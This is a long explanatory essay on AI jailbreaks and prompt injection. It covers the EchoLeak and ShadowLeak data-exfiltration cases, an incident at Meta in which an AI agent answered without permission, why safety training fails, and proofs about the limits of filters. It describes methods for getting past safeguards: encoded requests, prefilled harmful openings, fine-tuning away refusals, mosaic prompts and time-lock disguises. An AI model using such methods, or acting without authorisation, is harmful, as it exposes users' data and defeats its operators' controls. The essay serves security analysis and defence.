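EchoLeak was a prompt injection that got past Microsoft's classifier for injected instructions and two other protections meant to stop data from leaving. In *Breaking down 'EchoLeak'*, Ravia (2025), one of the discoverers, compares the email to a program with few privileges that uses a more powerful program to reach protected files, which is the confused deputy problem again. An outsider's text could direct the use of the employee's permissions, which were not excessive, since people need to read their own files. Ravia knew of no setting that an administrator could have changed to prevent the attack.

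Whether EchoLeak was also a jailbreak depends on the definition. Mia and colleagues distinguish how an attack gets in from what it aims to do, and they count an injection as a jailbreak only if it bypasses an explicit safety policy. EchoLeak arguably qualifies because it bypassed Microsoft's filters. But finding and summarising internal information is Copilot's normal function, so safety training against harmful requests would be unlikely to make it refuse.

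Microsoft finished fixing the flaw in May 2025 and reported no known attacks on customers. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) records that Microsoft rated its severity 9.3 out of 10, while the US government's vulnerability database listed it at 7.5.

Reddy and Gujral call EchoLeak the first real-world exploit of its kind, but while the product was real, nobody is known to have used the flaw against a customer. Willison, in *Breaking down 'EchoLeak'*, also describes it as an extended variant of attacks already seen in a dozen products. He attributes them all to a "lethal trifecta": access to private data, exposure to hostile text and a way to send data out. Microsoft had fixed an earlier flaw in Copilot in July 2024. As *Trust No AI* (2024) describes it, an injected email made Copilot collect information from the user's inbox, but the user had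 to click a link before the data left, which EchoLeak did not require.

The fix did not end the problem. On 3 December 2026 the same team, now part of Cato Networks, published three more zero-click injections, which *ReLeak* (Simonovich, 2026) presents as a sequel to EchoLeak. *An Unread Email Could Turn Microsoft 365 Copilot Into a Data Thief* (Faisal, 2026) reports that data could leave through images, through documents that Copilot created and through its tool for running code. Each new ability had given attackers another way to get data out, and Microsoft's protections against injection blocked none of the three attacks. Microsoft fixed the flaws between 17 September and 15 November, and Cato knows of no affected customers.

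Cato's researchers concluded that "too little progress has been made." The company sells AI security products, so it has an interest in saying this. But its researchers found three new routes for this attack in a product that Microsoft had been defending against it for more than a year.

### Other products and other causes

Other assistants have had similar flaws. PromptArmor's *Atlassian Rovo Exfiltrates Data, Bypassing Controls* describes an injection that made Rovo, the AI agent in Atlassian's workplace software, leak project tickets and internal documents without a click. The injection also bypassed the controls that an organisation can set on Rovo's web searches. In August 2026, Mascellino's *Researchers Uncover RovoBlast Vulnerability in Atlassian AI Assistant* reported another flaw in Rovo, since fixed, that let a single crafted link extract company data.

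Another injection, ShadowLeak, affected ChatGPT's Deep Research agent when a user had connected it to Gmail. A crafted email could make the agent send data from the inbox to an attacker. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* notes that the theft might leave no trace in the victim's browser or in the security software on company computers, because the agent ran on the provider's servers. Researchers reported the injection in June 2025, and a fix followed in early August.

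Some data exposures happen without anyone tricking the model. Wharton's *Two Early 2026 AI Exposures* (2026) describes a retailer whose AI chat system publicly exposed millions of customer interactions. This was a failure of access control, and a model that always followed its rules would not have prevented it.

Excess permissions can also include the right to publish. The data security company Cyberhaven gave agents built on five AI models simulated business tasks in which they could publish information externally. The agents disclosed confidential information in 87 of 100 tasks, according to Business Quarter's *AI agents disclose confidential corporate information* (2026). Cyberhaven sells protection against such leaks, and a simulation can't show how often they happen in real companies. Still, the result counts against version A, which leaves the model to decide what is confidential.

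An incident at Meta in March 2026 complicates the rule that a jailbreak exposes only what the model can reach. According to ITPro's *Meta engineer trusted advice from an AI agent*, an engineer asked a technical question on an internal forum. A colleague had an AI agent analyse the question, and the agent responded without permission. An employee acted on its flawed advice, which gave engineers access to large amounts of sensitive data they weren't authorised to see. There was no attacker, so this was neither a jailbreak nor an injection. But the employee had the access needed to carry out the advice, and an attacker who controlled an agent's output could exploit the same trust. When a company works out what its assistant can reach, it should include what its staff will do on the assistant's advice.

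None of these cases was a simple jailbreak by an employee or a customer, but that is only weak evidence that such jailbreaks are rare. Security researchers look for flaws that a vendor will fix and credit them for, and a remote attack by email is a more impressive find than a jailbreak of an HR assistant. An employee who has persuaded the assistant to reveal salaries also has good reason to keep quiet. The absence of known victims in the Copilot cases is more informative, though it too depends on whether Microsoft and the researchers could detect such data thefts.

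### Do companies have reason to care about jailbreaking?

In *Jailbreaking*, an article from a group at the Belgian university KU Leuven, Van hamme writes, "Companies do not care about jailbreaking, and we cannot (entirely) disagree!" One reason he gives is that criminals who want a model without refusals can download one, or remove the refusals by further training, which is easier and more lasting than hunting for prompts that work. The other is that a jailbroken chatbot mostly provides information that people can already find in search engines, textbooks or online communities.

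His point about information is weaker now that attackers use agents to carry out break-ins. His point about alternatives is still a good argument against the idea that one provider's refusals protect everyone, since attackers do switch models when one refuses. But it fails when the target is a company's own assistant, because a model downloaded from the internet has no access to the company's salary files.

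Van hamme largely anticipates this reply. He calls the low impact of jailbreaks temporary and expects the risk to grow as companies let models handle software engineering, payments and communication. He asks, "Would you trust an AI with full control over your email?" Many companies have since given assistants at least some control over email.

How much a company should care therefore depends on what it has connected to the model. If its chatbot has no tools and no private data, Van hamme's indifference is reasonable. If it runs version A, a single jailbreak can expose every file or change every record that the assistant can reach. Under version B, the company can be fairly relaxed about jailbreaks by its employees, but it still has to worry about text from outsiders, because when the assistant opens a hostile email, the model's resistance may be all that stops the sender from using the employee's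 permissions.

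## Why does safety training fail under deliberate pressure?

A criminal asking a commercial model for malware and an employee coaxing salary figures out of an HR assistant both have to get past the model's safety training. That training makes refusals much more common, but what it improves is the model's average behaviour on the requests its developer thought to include. An attacker can still succeed by finding one request that the model handles badly.

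### What RLHF optimises

RLHF starts with preference data. Developers collect prompts, have a model write two or more answers to each, and ask people which is better. Under the developer's guidelines, the better answer is usually a refusal if the prompt asks for malware and a useful answer if it asks for help with a tax form.

The developers then train a second model, the reward model, to predict these choices. It gives each answer $y$ to a prompt $x$ a score, $r(x,y)$. In the usual version, the predicted probability that a person prefers answer $y_1$ to answer $y_2$ is

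$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

The function $\sigma$ turns any number into a probability. Two answers with equal scores each have a 50% chance of being the favourite, and an answer that scores two points higher than the other has an 88% chance.

Finally, the developers adjust the language model so that its answers score well. They look for the weights $\theta$ that maximise

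$$\mathbb{E}_{x \sim D,\; y \sim \pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x)}\big[r(x,y)\big] \;-\; \beta\, \mathbb{E}_{x \sim D}\big[D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x) \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot \mid x)\big)\big]$$

- $D$ is the collection of training prompts, and $\mathbb{E}$ means an average.
- $\pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x)$ is the model in training, written as the probability it gives to each possible answer to $x$.
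- $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is a frozen copy of the model as it was before this stage.
- $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$, the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, measures how far the new probabilities have moved from the old ones. It is zero if they are identical.
- $\beta$ sets how heavily the objective penalises that movement.

The penalty stops the model from drifting into strange text that happens to score well, and helps it keep the abilities it already had.

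Both terms are averages over $D$. Suppose $D$ contains 100,000 prompts and the model answers one of them harmfully. The average reward falls by only a hundred-thousandth of the reward lost on that prompt. If the model fails on a wording that isn't in $D$, the average doesn't fall.

Attackers can use any wording they like. To promise safety against them, training would have to maximise the reward on the worst input they could send:

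$$\max_\theta \; \min_{x \in X} \; \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x)}\big[r(x,y)\big]$$

Here $X$ is the set of all possible inputs. Nobody can search it. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about $10^{94}$ different inputs that are just 20 tokens long. Even a perfect solution would guarantee only a good score from the reward model, which imitates a limited sample of human choices. (Whether any method could guarantee more is a separate, mathematical question.)

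In practice, models generalise from $D$ and refuse many harmful requests they have never seen, but the objective does not guarantee how far this generalisation extends. Developers also add known jailbreaks to $D$, which helps against those attacks and similar ones.

### Competing objectives and mismatched generalisation

In *Jailbroken*, Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt (2023) proposed two reasons why attackers find gaps in safety training. They tested 30 jailbreak methods, mostly on GPT-4 and Claude v1.3, both long obsolete.

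One proposed reason is competing objectives. Developers train a model to continue text plausibly, follow instructions and refuse harmful requests. An attacker can write a prompt in which refusing would mean breaking a harmless-looking instruction or continuing the text implausibly. In one test, the prompt included style rules that excluded the usual wording of a refusal, and GPT-4 complied with 25% of 32 harmful requests. When the researchers reversed the rules, it complied with none, so the content of the rules mattered, not just the prompt's length or oddness.

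Wei and colleagues traced this conflict to the training objective. GPT-4's training was based on that of InstructGPT, an OpenAI model whose objective included the KL penalty above and a term for predicting ordinary text. Safety therefore competed with both, even during safety training. A larger model trained the same way would have the same conflict.

The other reason, mismatched generalisation, is that a model's main training covers far more varied text than its safety training. The model may therefore understand a request in an unusual encoding, language or format without having learned to refuse it in that form. Greater ability can make this worse. Writing requests in one common encoding almost never worked against GPT-3.5 Turbo, which mostly couldn't read them, but GPT-4 could read them and complied with 34%.

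Without a jailbreak, GPT-4 answered 3% of the 32 requests and Claude v1.3 answered none. But at least one attack worked on each model for every request. Claude's results also show that training against one kind of attack can leave a model vulnerable to others. Claude resisted all the role-play jailbreaks, and even refused a harmless request presented in the same way, but other methods still worked.

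Later work has mostly kept these two explanations without settling how much each contributes. Wei and colleagues couldn't inspect the commercial models' training, so their evidence was indirect. *A Domain-Based Taxonomy of Jailbreak Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* (2025) still called their account a "prominent hypothesis" and said the causes of failure were insufficiently understood. *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* (2026) supports mismatched generalisation with a new test that combines attack techniques a model can resist individually. It also classes claims that a request is for education or research as attacks that exploit competing objectives. The false claims of authorised testing in Talos's logs look similar, because the attackers exploited developers' desire for models to help real testers.

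### Safety in the first few tokens

Refusals tend to begin with stock phrases. *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (Qi, Panda and colleagues, 2024) reports that Llama-2-7B-Chat, an open-weight model from Meta, began 96.1% of its answers to 330 harmful instructions with "I cannot" or "I apologize".

The researchers then made the version of the model without safety training begin its answers with a refusal phrase. Its rate of harmful answers fell from 68.6% to as little as 2.1%, because text that begins with a refusal normally continues as one. Safety training can therefore make a model look safe by changing little more than the opening words of its answers.

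The probability of a harmful answer $h$ to a prompt $x$ shows why this is fragile. It is the probability of the answer's first token, $h_1$, multiplied by the probability of the rest once that token is in place:

$$\pi(h \mid x) = \pi(h_1 \mid x) \times \pi(h_{>1} \mid x, h_1)$$

Safety training can make harmful answers rare just by making the model unlikely to begin one. If an attacker gets the model past its opening, it may be as likely to continue with harmful content as it was before safety training. When Qi and colleagues supplied the first five tokens of a harmful answer, Llama-2 produced harmful content 42.1% of the time. With 40 tokens, it did so 57.0% of the time.

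This account covers several kinds of attack that had seemed unrelated. Attackers who use programs to optimise nonsense strings are usually trying to make the model begin its reply by agreeing. Others ask for the same answer many times, with varied settings, hoping that one reply won't begin with the usual refusal.

Two features of training encourage this shortcut. The example answers people write for training rarely start to help and then refuse. In RLHF, the model learns from its own answers, so once it nearly always opens with a refusal, it gets almost no practice at recovering from a bad start. *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment* (Lyu, Cai and colleagues, 2026) adds a mathematical explanation. Training changes a model most where its predictions are poor. After "I cannot", even a model without safety training predicts the rest of a refusal fairly well, so it learns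 little from the later tokens. *Rethinking Deep Alignment Through The Lens Of Incomplete Learning* (2025) argues that learning is similarly concentrated in the early tokens whether developers train on written examples, use RLHF, or train directly on preference pairs without a reward model.

Qi and colleagues tried to deepen the safety training with 256 examples in which an answer starts harmfully and then turns into a refusal. The five-token attack's success rate fell from 42.1% to 2.8%. The success rate of an attack using optimised strings fell only by about half, from 36.5% to 18.4% on the same instructions, so shallow safety training can't fully explain why that attack works.

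Newer training methods affect later parts of the answer. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) trained models in stages, which suppressed harmful text between tokens 20 and 100 about 2.7 times as strongly as standard preference training did. *SAVeR$^2$* (2026) trained models to reason about safety, which changed their predictions throughout answers to harmful requests but had little effect on answers to ordinary requests. Shallow safety is therefore avoidable, although *ShallowDefend* (October 2026) still describes it as the known condition of current models.

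Protecting a longer opening of the response may also be the wrong goal, because Lyu and colleagues found that a model can turn to harmful text well after it has begun to refuse. They instead trained models to recover from the worst of a random sample of harmful interruptions. This moves training slightly closer to the worst-case objective, and the models resisted such interruptions better. But the worst case in a random sample can be much milder than the worst an attacker can find.

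### Refusal as a direction inside the model

As a model processes text, it represents each token as a long list of numbers, called activations. Researchers treat each list as a point in a space with thousands of dimensions, where a concept may correspond to a direction. *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (Arditi, Obeso et al., 2024) compared activations on harmful and harmless instructions in 13 open-weight chat models with up to 72 billion weights, and found one direction in each model that largely controlled refusal.

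Removing this direction made the models answer harmful requests they had previously refused, and adding it made them refuse harmless ones. One model declined to list the health benefits of yoga on the grounds that yoga could be dangerous. Because the researchers changed the direction themselves and refusals changed both ways, this is stronger evidence that the direction causes refusal than a correlation would be. They also found that an optimised nonsense string suppresses the same direction, which links a jailbreak typed into a prompt to a mechanism inside the model.

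Only someone with the model's weights can remove the direction itself. After this change, the smallest Llama-2 model tested complied with 22.6% of harmful requests with its standard system prompt and 79.9% without it. The prompt gives little protection in practice, because anyone who has the weights can leave it out.

Researchers have since found that refusal involves more than a single direction. Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026), in *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, compared 11 sets of prompts that models decline for different reasons, such as danger, missing information or a task beyond the model's abilities. The directions for these sets differed considerably, but strengthening any of them had much the same effect, making the model refuse more harmful requests and more harmless ones. Removing the safety direction eliminated most safety refusals. In some of the other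 groups, the models still refused about 30 to 50% of the requests they should decline, in a test built so that the unmodified models refused half. The original finding therefore holds up well enough for an attacker with the weights, because the refusals that survive are mostly not safety refusals.

A more useful explanation for defenders separates recognising harm from refusing. *Minionese* (2026) summarises work by Zhao and colleagues showing that models represent the two separately, so a jailbroken model may still recognise a request as harmful while complying with it. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) found a similar gap during harmful answers. Signs of harm in the model's activations grew clearer as the answer continued, but appeared mainly when the researchers inserted the markers that normally open the model's turn. After safety training, the model could evidently detect the harm but did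 not reliably stop. Developers can try to read these signals directly or use a separate classifier to decide whether to refuse.

### What reasoning before answering changes

Many newer models write out their reasoning before they answer. OpenAI's *Deliberative alignment* (2024) describes teaching the company's o-series models the text of its safety policies and training them to reason about those policies before answering. This ought to help with both of the problems Wei and colleagues identified, because a model that works out what a request is really for depends less on having seen similar wording in training. In OpenAI's own tests of models that are now old, The Decoder reported, o1 did better than GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro at rejecting harmful requests while allowing appropriate ones.

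But visible reasoning may have less influence than it seems on whether a model refuses or answers. Ri, Panigrahi and Arora (2026), in *Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?*, studied four open-weight reasoning models with roughly 7 to 20 billion weights, using 2,500 harmful prompts and 2,885 harmless ones. They trained a simple predictor on the activations at the start of the reasoning. Given one request that the model would refuse and one that it would answer, the predictor told them apart 84 to 95% of the time. After the first fifth of the reasoning, the outcome rarely changed. About 74% of the passages in which a model appeared to change its mind came when the outcome was already nearly fixed.

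An early decision can still be a good one, since many requests are obviously harmful or obviously fine. The researchers therefore compared each model with its reasoning switched on and off. Between 70% and 97% of prompts got the same result either way. With reasoning on, no model improved on both harmful and harmless prompts. Three models tended to comply too readily, and the fourth, OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B, tended to refuse too much.

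These results are compatible with OpenAI's. Ri and colleagues tested whether reasoning about a particular request improves the decision, whereas OpenAI reported on models that had also been trained to reason about a policy, which could improve their immediate reactions. However, Ri and colleagues also found that several methods of training models to reason about safety mostly increased refusals of harmless requests. Their four models are much smaller than the leading commercial ones, which may deliberate more effectively.

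Pathmanathan and Huang (2026), in *Deliberative Alignment is Deep, but Uncertainty Remains*, found another weakness in small models that had learned safety reasoning from stronger ones. They sampled eight answers to each harmful request. In many cases where a model gave an unsafe answer, it gave a safe one more than half the time when asked again. The unsafe answers were also closer to what the model would have produced before this training, which suggests that the old behaviour survived alongside the new. They cut attack success by 28 to 35% on average across three tests by picking whichever of the eight answers least resembled the old model's.

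### Removing safety on purpose

Fine-tuning means training a finished model further on new examples. Businesses do it to teach a model their house style, their products or a particular task. Fine-tuning changes the same weights that produce refusals, and it usually optimizes only for closely matching the new examples. Refusals can therefore weaken unless whoever runs the training adds something to protect them.

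An attacker who can fine-tune a model needs very little data to undo its safety training. When Qi and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat on 100 harmful questions with harmful answers, its rate of harmful answers rose from 1.5% to 87.9% after six updates to its weights. Fine-tuning changed the first few tokens of its answers the most, as the shallow-safety account predicts.

In February 2026, Microsoft researchers showed in *GRP-Obliteration* (Russinovich, Cai and colleagues, 2026) that training a model on a single prompt could be enough to undo its safety training. The lead author, Mark Russinovich, had written about Windows security boundaries in 2007. The researchers tested 15 open-weight models with 7 to 20 billion weights, from the GPT-OSS, DeepSeek, Gemma, Llama, Ministral and Qwen families. The prompt asked for a fake news article that could cause panic. It didn't mention violence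 or crime, and the researchers supplied no example answer.

The training used an objective of the same general form as RLHF, a reward minus a penalty for drifting from the starting model, but it rewarded compliance with harmful requests. The penalty normally preserves a model's abilities during safety training, and here it helped preserve them while the new training undid the safety training.

The researchers measured harmful compliance on five safety tests and general ability on six others. They multiplied the attack success rate by the share of ability each model kept, so a model that complied with everything but became incoherent would score badly. Training on the single prompt averaged 79% on this combined measure, close to the 81% from training on a larger set. Removing the refusal direction that Arditi and colleagues found averaged 69%.

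After training that touched only one category of harm, the attack success rate against GPT-OSS-20B rose from 13% to 93% on a test called Sorry-Bench, and reached at least 60% in each of the test's 44 categories. On another test, StrongREJECT, the rate rose from zero to 46%.

The training seems to have weakened the model's ability to recognize harm, as well as its habit of refusing. When the researchers asked Google's Gemma3-12B-It to rate the harmfulness of 100 requests from 0 to 9, its average rating fell from 7.97 before the training to 5.96 after it, and 93% of the requests got a lower score. A jailbreak prompt may leave this ability intact, but the result suggests that fine-tuning can damage it. If so, a company couldn't rely on a model altered this way to flag its own harmful answers.

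The attack requires control over the model's training, so a customer typing into a chatbot can't carry it out. The study also didn't include any of the leading commercial models. Microsoft says that it is "not arguing that today's alignment strategies are ineffective", and that in many deployments they meaningfully reduce harmful output. The study matters most to companies that download modified models from strangers. A model with its safety removed could still pass every test of ordinary ability, so a company that ran only those tests wouldn't notice the change.

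### Losing safety by accident

A company that fine-tunes a model on its own harmless records isn't rewarding harmful answers, so Microsoft's figures are a poor guide to what will happen to it. Qi and colleagues measured this more ordinary risk by fine-tuning Llama-2 and Google's Gemma on three harmless tasks. The table shows how often each model then complied with harmful requests, with their deliberate attack for comparison. (That attack's figure for Llama-2 comes from a separate, repeated experiment, so it differs slightly from the one above.)

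| Fine-tuning data | Llama-2-7B-Chat | Gemma-1.1-7B-IT |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.5% | 1.8% |
| Summaries of chat conversations | 23.4% | 2.0% |
| Database queries | 15.4% | 2.8% |
| School mathematics problems | 3.3% | 2.9% |
| 100 harmful examples | 88.9% | 81.6% |

Harmless training seriously damaged Llama-2's safety training on two of the three tasks and hardly affected Gemma's, but training meant to remove the safeguards broke them in both models. A model's resistance to accidental loss is therefore weak evidence that it will resist an attacker.

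Both models are from before 2025, but the problem has persisted. Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models*, distinguish deliberate attacks from safety alignment drift, in which continued training moves a model away from its original safety policy. In their own experiments, fine-tuning on entirely harmless examples could still compromise a model's safety. Drift can also make a model refuse more harmless requests, which staff are more likely to notice and complain about. The success of the attacks they tested depended heavily on the model and didn't consistently rise or fall with its size, so a company can't assume a larger model will be safer to customise.

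Whoever runs the fine-tuning can reduce the damage. Qi and colleagues added a penalty for changing the first five tokens of the model's answers. With the penalty, Llama-2 complied with 3.2% of harmful requests after training on the chat summaries, instead of 23.4%, and its summaries were almost as good. When the model was trained on the 100 harmful examples, the penalty cut compliance from 88.9% to 4.6%. An AI provider could apply such a penalty when customers fine-tune models through its service, but nobody can force a person who has downloaded the weights to use it.

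Microsoft advises companies to run safety tests alongside the usual tests of ability whenever they adapt a model. The developer's published safety results cover only the original model, so each customised version needs its own tests.

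## Can jailbreaks be ruled out in principle?

RLHF provides no guarantee against unusual inputs, but a better method might. Since 2023, several research groups have tried to prove that certain kinds of defence can never be complete. Each proof depends on assumptions about the model, the defence or the attacker, and a company needs to know whether those assumptions hold for its product.

### Bringing out a rare behaviour

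Wolf, Avnery and colleagues (2023), in *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models*, studied models that safety training has made well behaved most of the time. They describe the probabilities a model gives to text as a mixture of two sources:

$$P = \alpha P_- + (1-\alpha) P_+$$

$P_-$ produces badly behaved text and $P_+$ produces well-behaved text. The weight of $P_-$ before any prompt is $\alpha$, and safety training makes it small. The mixture is only a mathematical description, so the model need not contain two separate parts.

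Every sentence has a score from −1 (very bad) to +1 (very good), and there are two further assumptions. The first is that the bad source's average score is no higher than some negative number $\gamma$, whatever the prompt. The second is that the two sources stay distinguishable, meaning that the average KL divergence between their predictions for the next sentence stays above some number $\beta$, however much bad text has come before.

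Under these assumptions, some prompt will bring the model's average score below $\gamma + \epsilon$, for any positive $\epsilon$, however small. The model then behaves almost as badly as $P_-$ alone. The prompt needs no more than about this many sentences:

$$\frac{1}{\beta}\left(\log\frac{1}{\alpha} + \log\frac{1}{\epsilon} + \log 4\right)$$

The proof relies on a model continuing a text in the manner of whichever source the text so far resembles. An attacker can exploit this by writing sentences that $P_-$ would be much more likely to produce than $P_+$. On average, each sentence multiplies the odds in favour of $P_-$ by at least $e^\beta$, so even if $P_-$ starts with a tiny weight, that weight soon becomes large.

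From experiments on Meta's Llama models, Wolf and colleagues estimated that $\log(1/\alpha)$ was between 18 and 30 and $\beta$ between 5 and 20. The values that most favour the defender are 30 and 5, respectively. The bad source then starts with a weight of about one in ten trillion, but seven sentences are enough when $\epsilon = 0.1$.

Some common defences make the attacker write more. With a protective system prompt, the prompt length that guarantees the attacker's success grows roughly in proportion to the system prompt's length. In a conversation, the model's own refusals count as evidence for $P_+$, which the attacker has to outweigh. Generating 100 answers and picking the best-behaved one helps very little, adding less than one sentence to the required length when $\beta = 5$.

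This theorem applies only if the bad behaviour belongs to a persistent pattern that context can strengthen. A popular summary, that a prompt can bring out any behaviour that has a non-zero probability, leaves out this condition. If a model gives a harmful answer to one request in a thousand, at random, whatever the prompt, the behaviour has a non-zero probability, but no prompt can make it more likely.

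Real models seem to have such patterns. Wolf and colleagues fine-tuned a copy of Llama 2 13B Chat to be disagreeable and used its sentences as prompts for the original, which turned disagreeable after roughly three of them. The default system prompt delayed this by about one sentence. But making a model disagreeable for a sentence is much easier than getting a working exploit from it. An attacker also has no direct access to $P_-$ and must find a substitute, such as the fine-tuned copy.

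If safety training only makes bad behaviour rare, the theorem is a reason not to expect it to prevent every jailbreak of a deployed system. The theorem is only about the model, so it doesn't cover a separate classifier that blocks the attacker's prompt.

### Filters that judge meaning

Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues (2023), in *LLM Censorship*, asked what such filters can achieve. They defined censorship as restricting a model's inputs or outputs to a permitted set, and focused mainly on filters that judge a text by its meaning, for example by whether it explains how to commit a crime.

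Glukhov and colleagues' first argument uses Rice's theorem (1953). The theorem shows that no procedure can decide, for every program, whether its behaviour has a given property, unless all programs have it or none do. Models read and write programs, so no filter can correctly classify every program as harmful or harmless. Antivirus software has the same limitation. The researchers accept that the theorem does not strictly apply to real computers, because it assumes unlimited memory.

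Their second argument works for texts of limited length. It assumes that the model can encode its answer in whatever way the user asks, that the user can decode it, and that the filter has access only to the output, not to the code. A harmful answer is still harmful when encoded, because the user can decode it. Any permitted text could be the encoded form of a forbidden text, because the user can choose a code that turns one into the other. A filter that never lets a harmful answer through would therefore have to block everything.

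This result is weaker in practice. A filter that also reads the user's request may see the instruction to encode the answer, and the researchers acknowledge that the strict result does not apply to such filters. Ordinary encryption also produces gibberish, which a cautious operator could block.

The third argument applies even to filters that only look for forbidden words or patterns. A user can ask for harmless-looking pieces in separate conversations and combine them into something forbidden. Glukhov and colleagues call this a mosaic prompt. For example, ransomware consists of functions that each have legitimate uses. A filter that judges one conversation at a time never receives the whole program. The espionage group that used Claude Code split up its operation in a similar way.

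Mosaic prompts require the attacker to know which pieces to request and how they fit together. Any text is a combination of letters, but getting the letters from a model doesn't help someone who doesn't already know the text. The method is therefore more useful to an expert who wants to save time than to a novice who wants to learn.

Glukhov and colleagues concluded that developers should treat censorship as a security problem and use tools such as access control and user monitoring. They also described a much stricter option, which limits the model to choosing from a small set of approved templates. Staff could check every template in advance, but the model would be much less useful.

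### Filters weaker than the model

Developers usually make safety filters much smaller than the models they protect, because a large filter would be slow and expensive. Ball, Gluch and colleagues proved in *Computational Barriers to Filtering for AI Alignment* (2026) that this difference in computing power can make a filter fail.

Their proof assumes that time-lock puzzles exist. A time-lock puzzle hides a message that anyone can eventually read, but only after a set number of steps that must happen one after another. In the standard version, the puzzle's maker multiplies two large secret primes to get $n$, picks a number $r$, and uses this value as the key to the message:

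$$r^{2^t} \bmod n$$

Someone who doesn't know the primes has to square $r$ repeatedly, $t$ times, and using more computers doesn't help. The maker can use the primes to take a shortcut. If $t$ is a billion and $n$ is 2,048 bits long, the maker needs only a few thousand multiplications. Cryptographers believe, but have not proved, that nobody without the primes has a comparable shortcut.

In the proof, the attacker locks a harmful request in a puzzle disguised as random numbers. Text generators use random numbers to choose each word, so the attacker can generate an innocent-looking prompt by using the disguised puzzle instead. The target model recovers the numbers from the words, solves the puzzle and answers the hidden request. A filter without time to solve the puzzle can't tell this prompt from an innocent one, provided that innocent prompts vary enough to hide it. The filter therefore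 has to let the attack through or block innocent users too.

Marinov and Fitzgerald (2026) explain in *Lecture 18*, their notes on a class that Gluch taught at MIT, that the theorem rules out a low-compute filter that would work for every possible model. It does not establish that any given deployed model can be jailbroken. Quanta Magazine's *Cryptographers Show That AI Protections Will Always Have Holes* (2025) overstates the theorem by reporting that the results should hold for any alignment system based on filters, because the target model in the proof is one the researchers designed to find and solve these puzzles. The theorem matters most to a regulator or customer who wants to add a filter to a model they can't inspect.

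The theorem also requires a very large gap in computing power between the model and the filter. If the model takes $t$ steps, the theorem covers filters that take fewer than about $t^\varepsilon$, for some $\varepsilon$ below one. If $\varepsilon$ were one half and the model took a trillion steps, the theorem would cover only filters that took fewer than about a million. A filter a tenth of the model's size might therefore fall outside the theorem. But only sequential steps count, and a model that reasons for thousands of tokens takes many more of these than a classifier that reads the prompt once.

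The theorem does not rule out a filter as powerful as the model. Marinov and Fitzgerald point out that using one mostly moves the problem to the filter, since the developer would then have to align it as well.

A much simpler version of the attack works against real filters. Ball and colleagues tested two small filters with 1,097 known jailbreak prompts. Llama Guard 2 let through 34% of the prompts as written and 88% in one simple encoding. For ShieldGemma, the figures were 79% and 92%. These figures measure only the filters, because the models behind them had been fine-tuned to answer harmful questions. Fairoze and colleagues also got encoded requests past the filters on Gemini, DeepSeek and Grok, according to Quanta Magazine. A developer can train a filter to recognise a known encoding, but the theorem concerns disguises that no sufficiently weak filter could recognise.

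Ball and colleagues separately proved that a filter checking the model's output can fail, even if it has more computing power than the model, when working out whether the output is harmful takes too long. Their example of harm that is hard to spot is a business plan that cuts costs by subtly recommending the exclusion of certain clients. They accept that a filter is easy to build when harmful output is easy to recognise.

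A filter can also rewrite prompts instead of blocking them. Bhatt, Munshi and colleagues (2026) proved in *The Defense Trilemma* that such a filter can't make every output safe if it leaves safe prompts unchanged and rewrites similar prompts in similar ways. They treat prompts as points in a continuous space, where safe prompts shade gradually into unsafe ones. A filter that meets both conditions must also leave unchanged some prompt exactly on the line between safe and unsafe. The researchers verified the proof with Lean, a program that checks mathematical proofs.

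A filter that refuses some prompts makes a sudden jump, so this theorem doesn't apply to it. Bhatt and colleagues also exclude safety training and output filters. They proved another version that doesn't assume continuous spaces, in which a filter that makes every output safe must sometimes turn different prompts into the same prompt. This matters little to the defender if the different prompts are two harmful requests that get the same refusal.

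### Gödel's theorem and guardrails

*Robust AI Security and Alignment: A Sisyphean Endeavor?* (Vassilev, 2026) makes the broadest claim. Apostol Vassilev is a scientist at NIST, the US standards agency, which announced the paper in June 2026 as a proof that no fixed set of guardrails can withstand every adversarial prompt.

Vassilev models guardrails as a checker that accepts a statement only if it receives a proof it can verify. He assumes there are infinitely many forbidden prompts, since anyone can lengthen one by adding harmless words. His proof adapts Gregory Chaitin's version of Gödel's incompleteness theorem, which showed that no finite set of rules can prove every mathematical truth.

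The proof uses statements of the form "every program that prints the prompt $x$ is longer than $n$". Only finitely many programs have length $n$ or less, so the statement is true of all but finitely many forbidden prompts. Suppose the checker could verify a proof of the statement for some forbidden prompt. A short program could then search through all the prompts and proofs until it found a proof that the checker accepts, and print the corresponding prompt. For large $n$, this program would be shorter than $n$, which contradicts the statement. The checker therefore can't verify any of these statements when $n$ is large, even though many are true.

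This is less than Vassilev and NIST claim. The statements concern the length of programs that print a prompt, and a guardrail can recognise a prompt as forbidden without knowing anything about those lengths. A guardrail that blocked every prompt would be useless, but no attack could get past it, and the proof would still apply to its checker. The proof therefore can't establish by itself that some prompt evades every guardrail. Vassilev's version for prompts of limited length has the same gap.

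His better argument is that language is ambiguous. Someone who asks how people break the encryption that banks use may want a history, an academic discussion or instructions for an attack. No filter can always identify which from the words alone, because that depends on who is asking and why. The models in Talos's logs had the same problem with people who claimed to be authorised testers.

Vassilev recommends searching constantly for new jailbreaks, updating guardrails against them, and preparing to limit the damage when one succeeds. This advice doesn't depend on the Gödel argument. The work would never end, but it would still be useful, because an update can stop prompts that worked before. He told NIST that the aim is to make new exploits require more resources than attackers have.

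### What an existence proof leaves out

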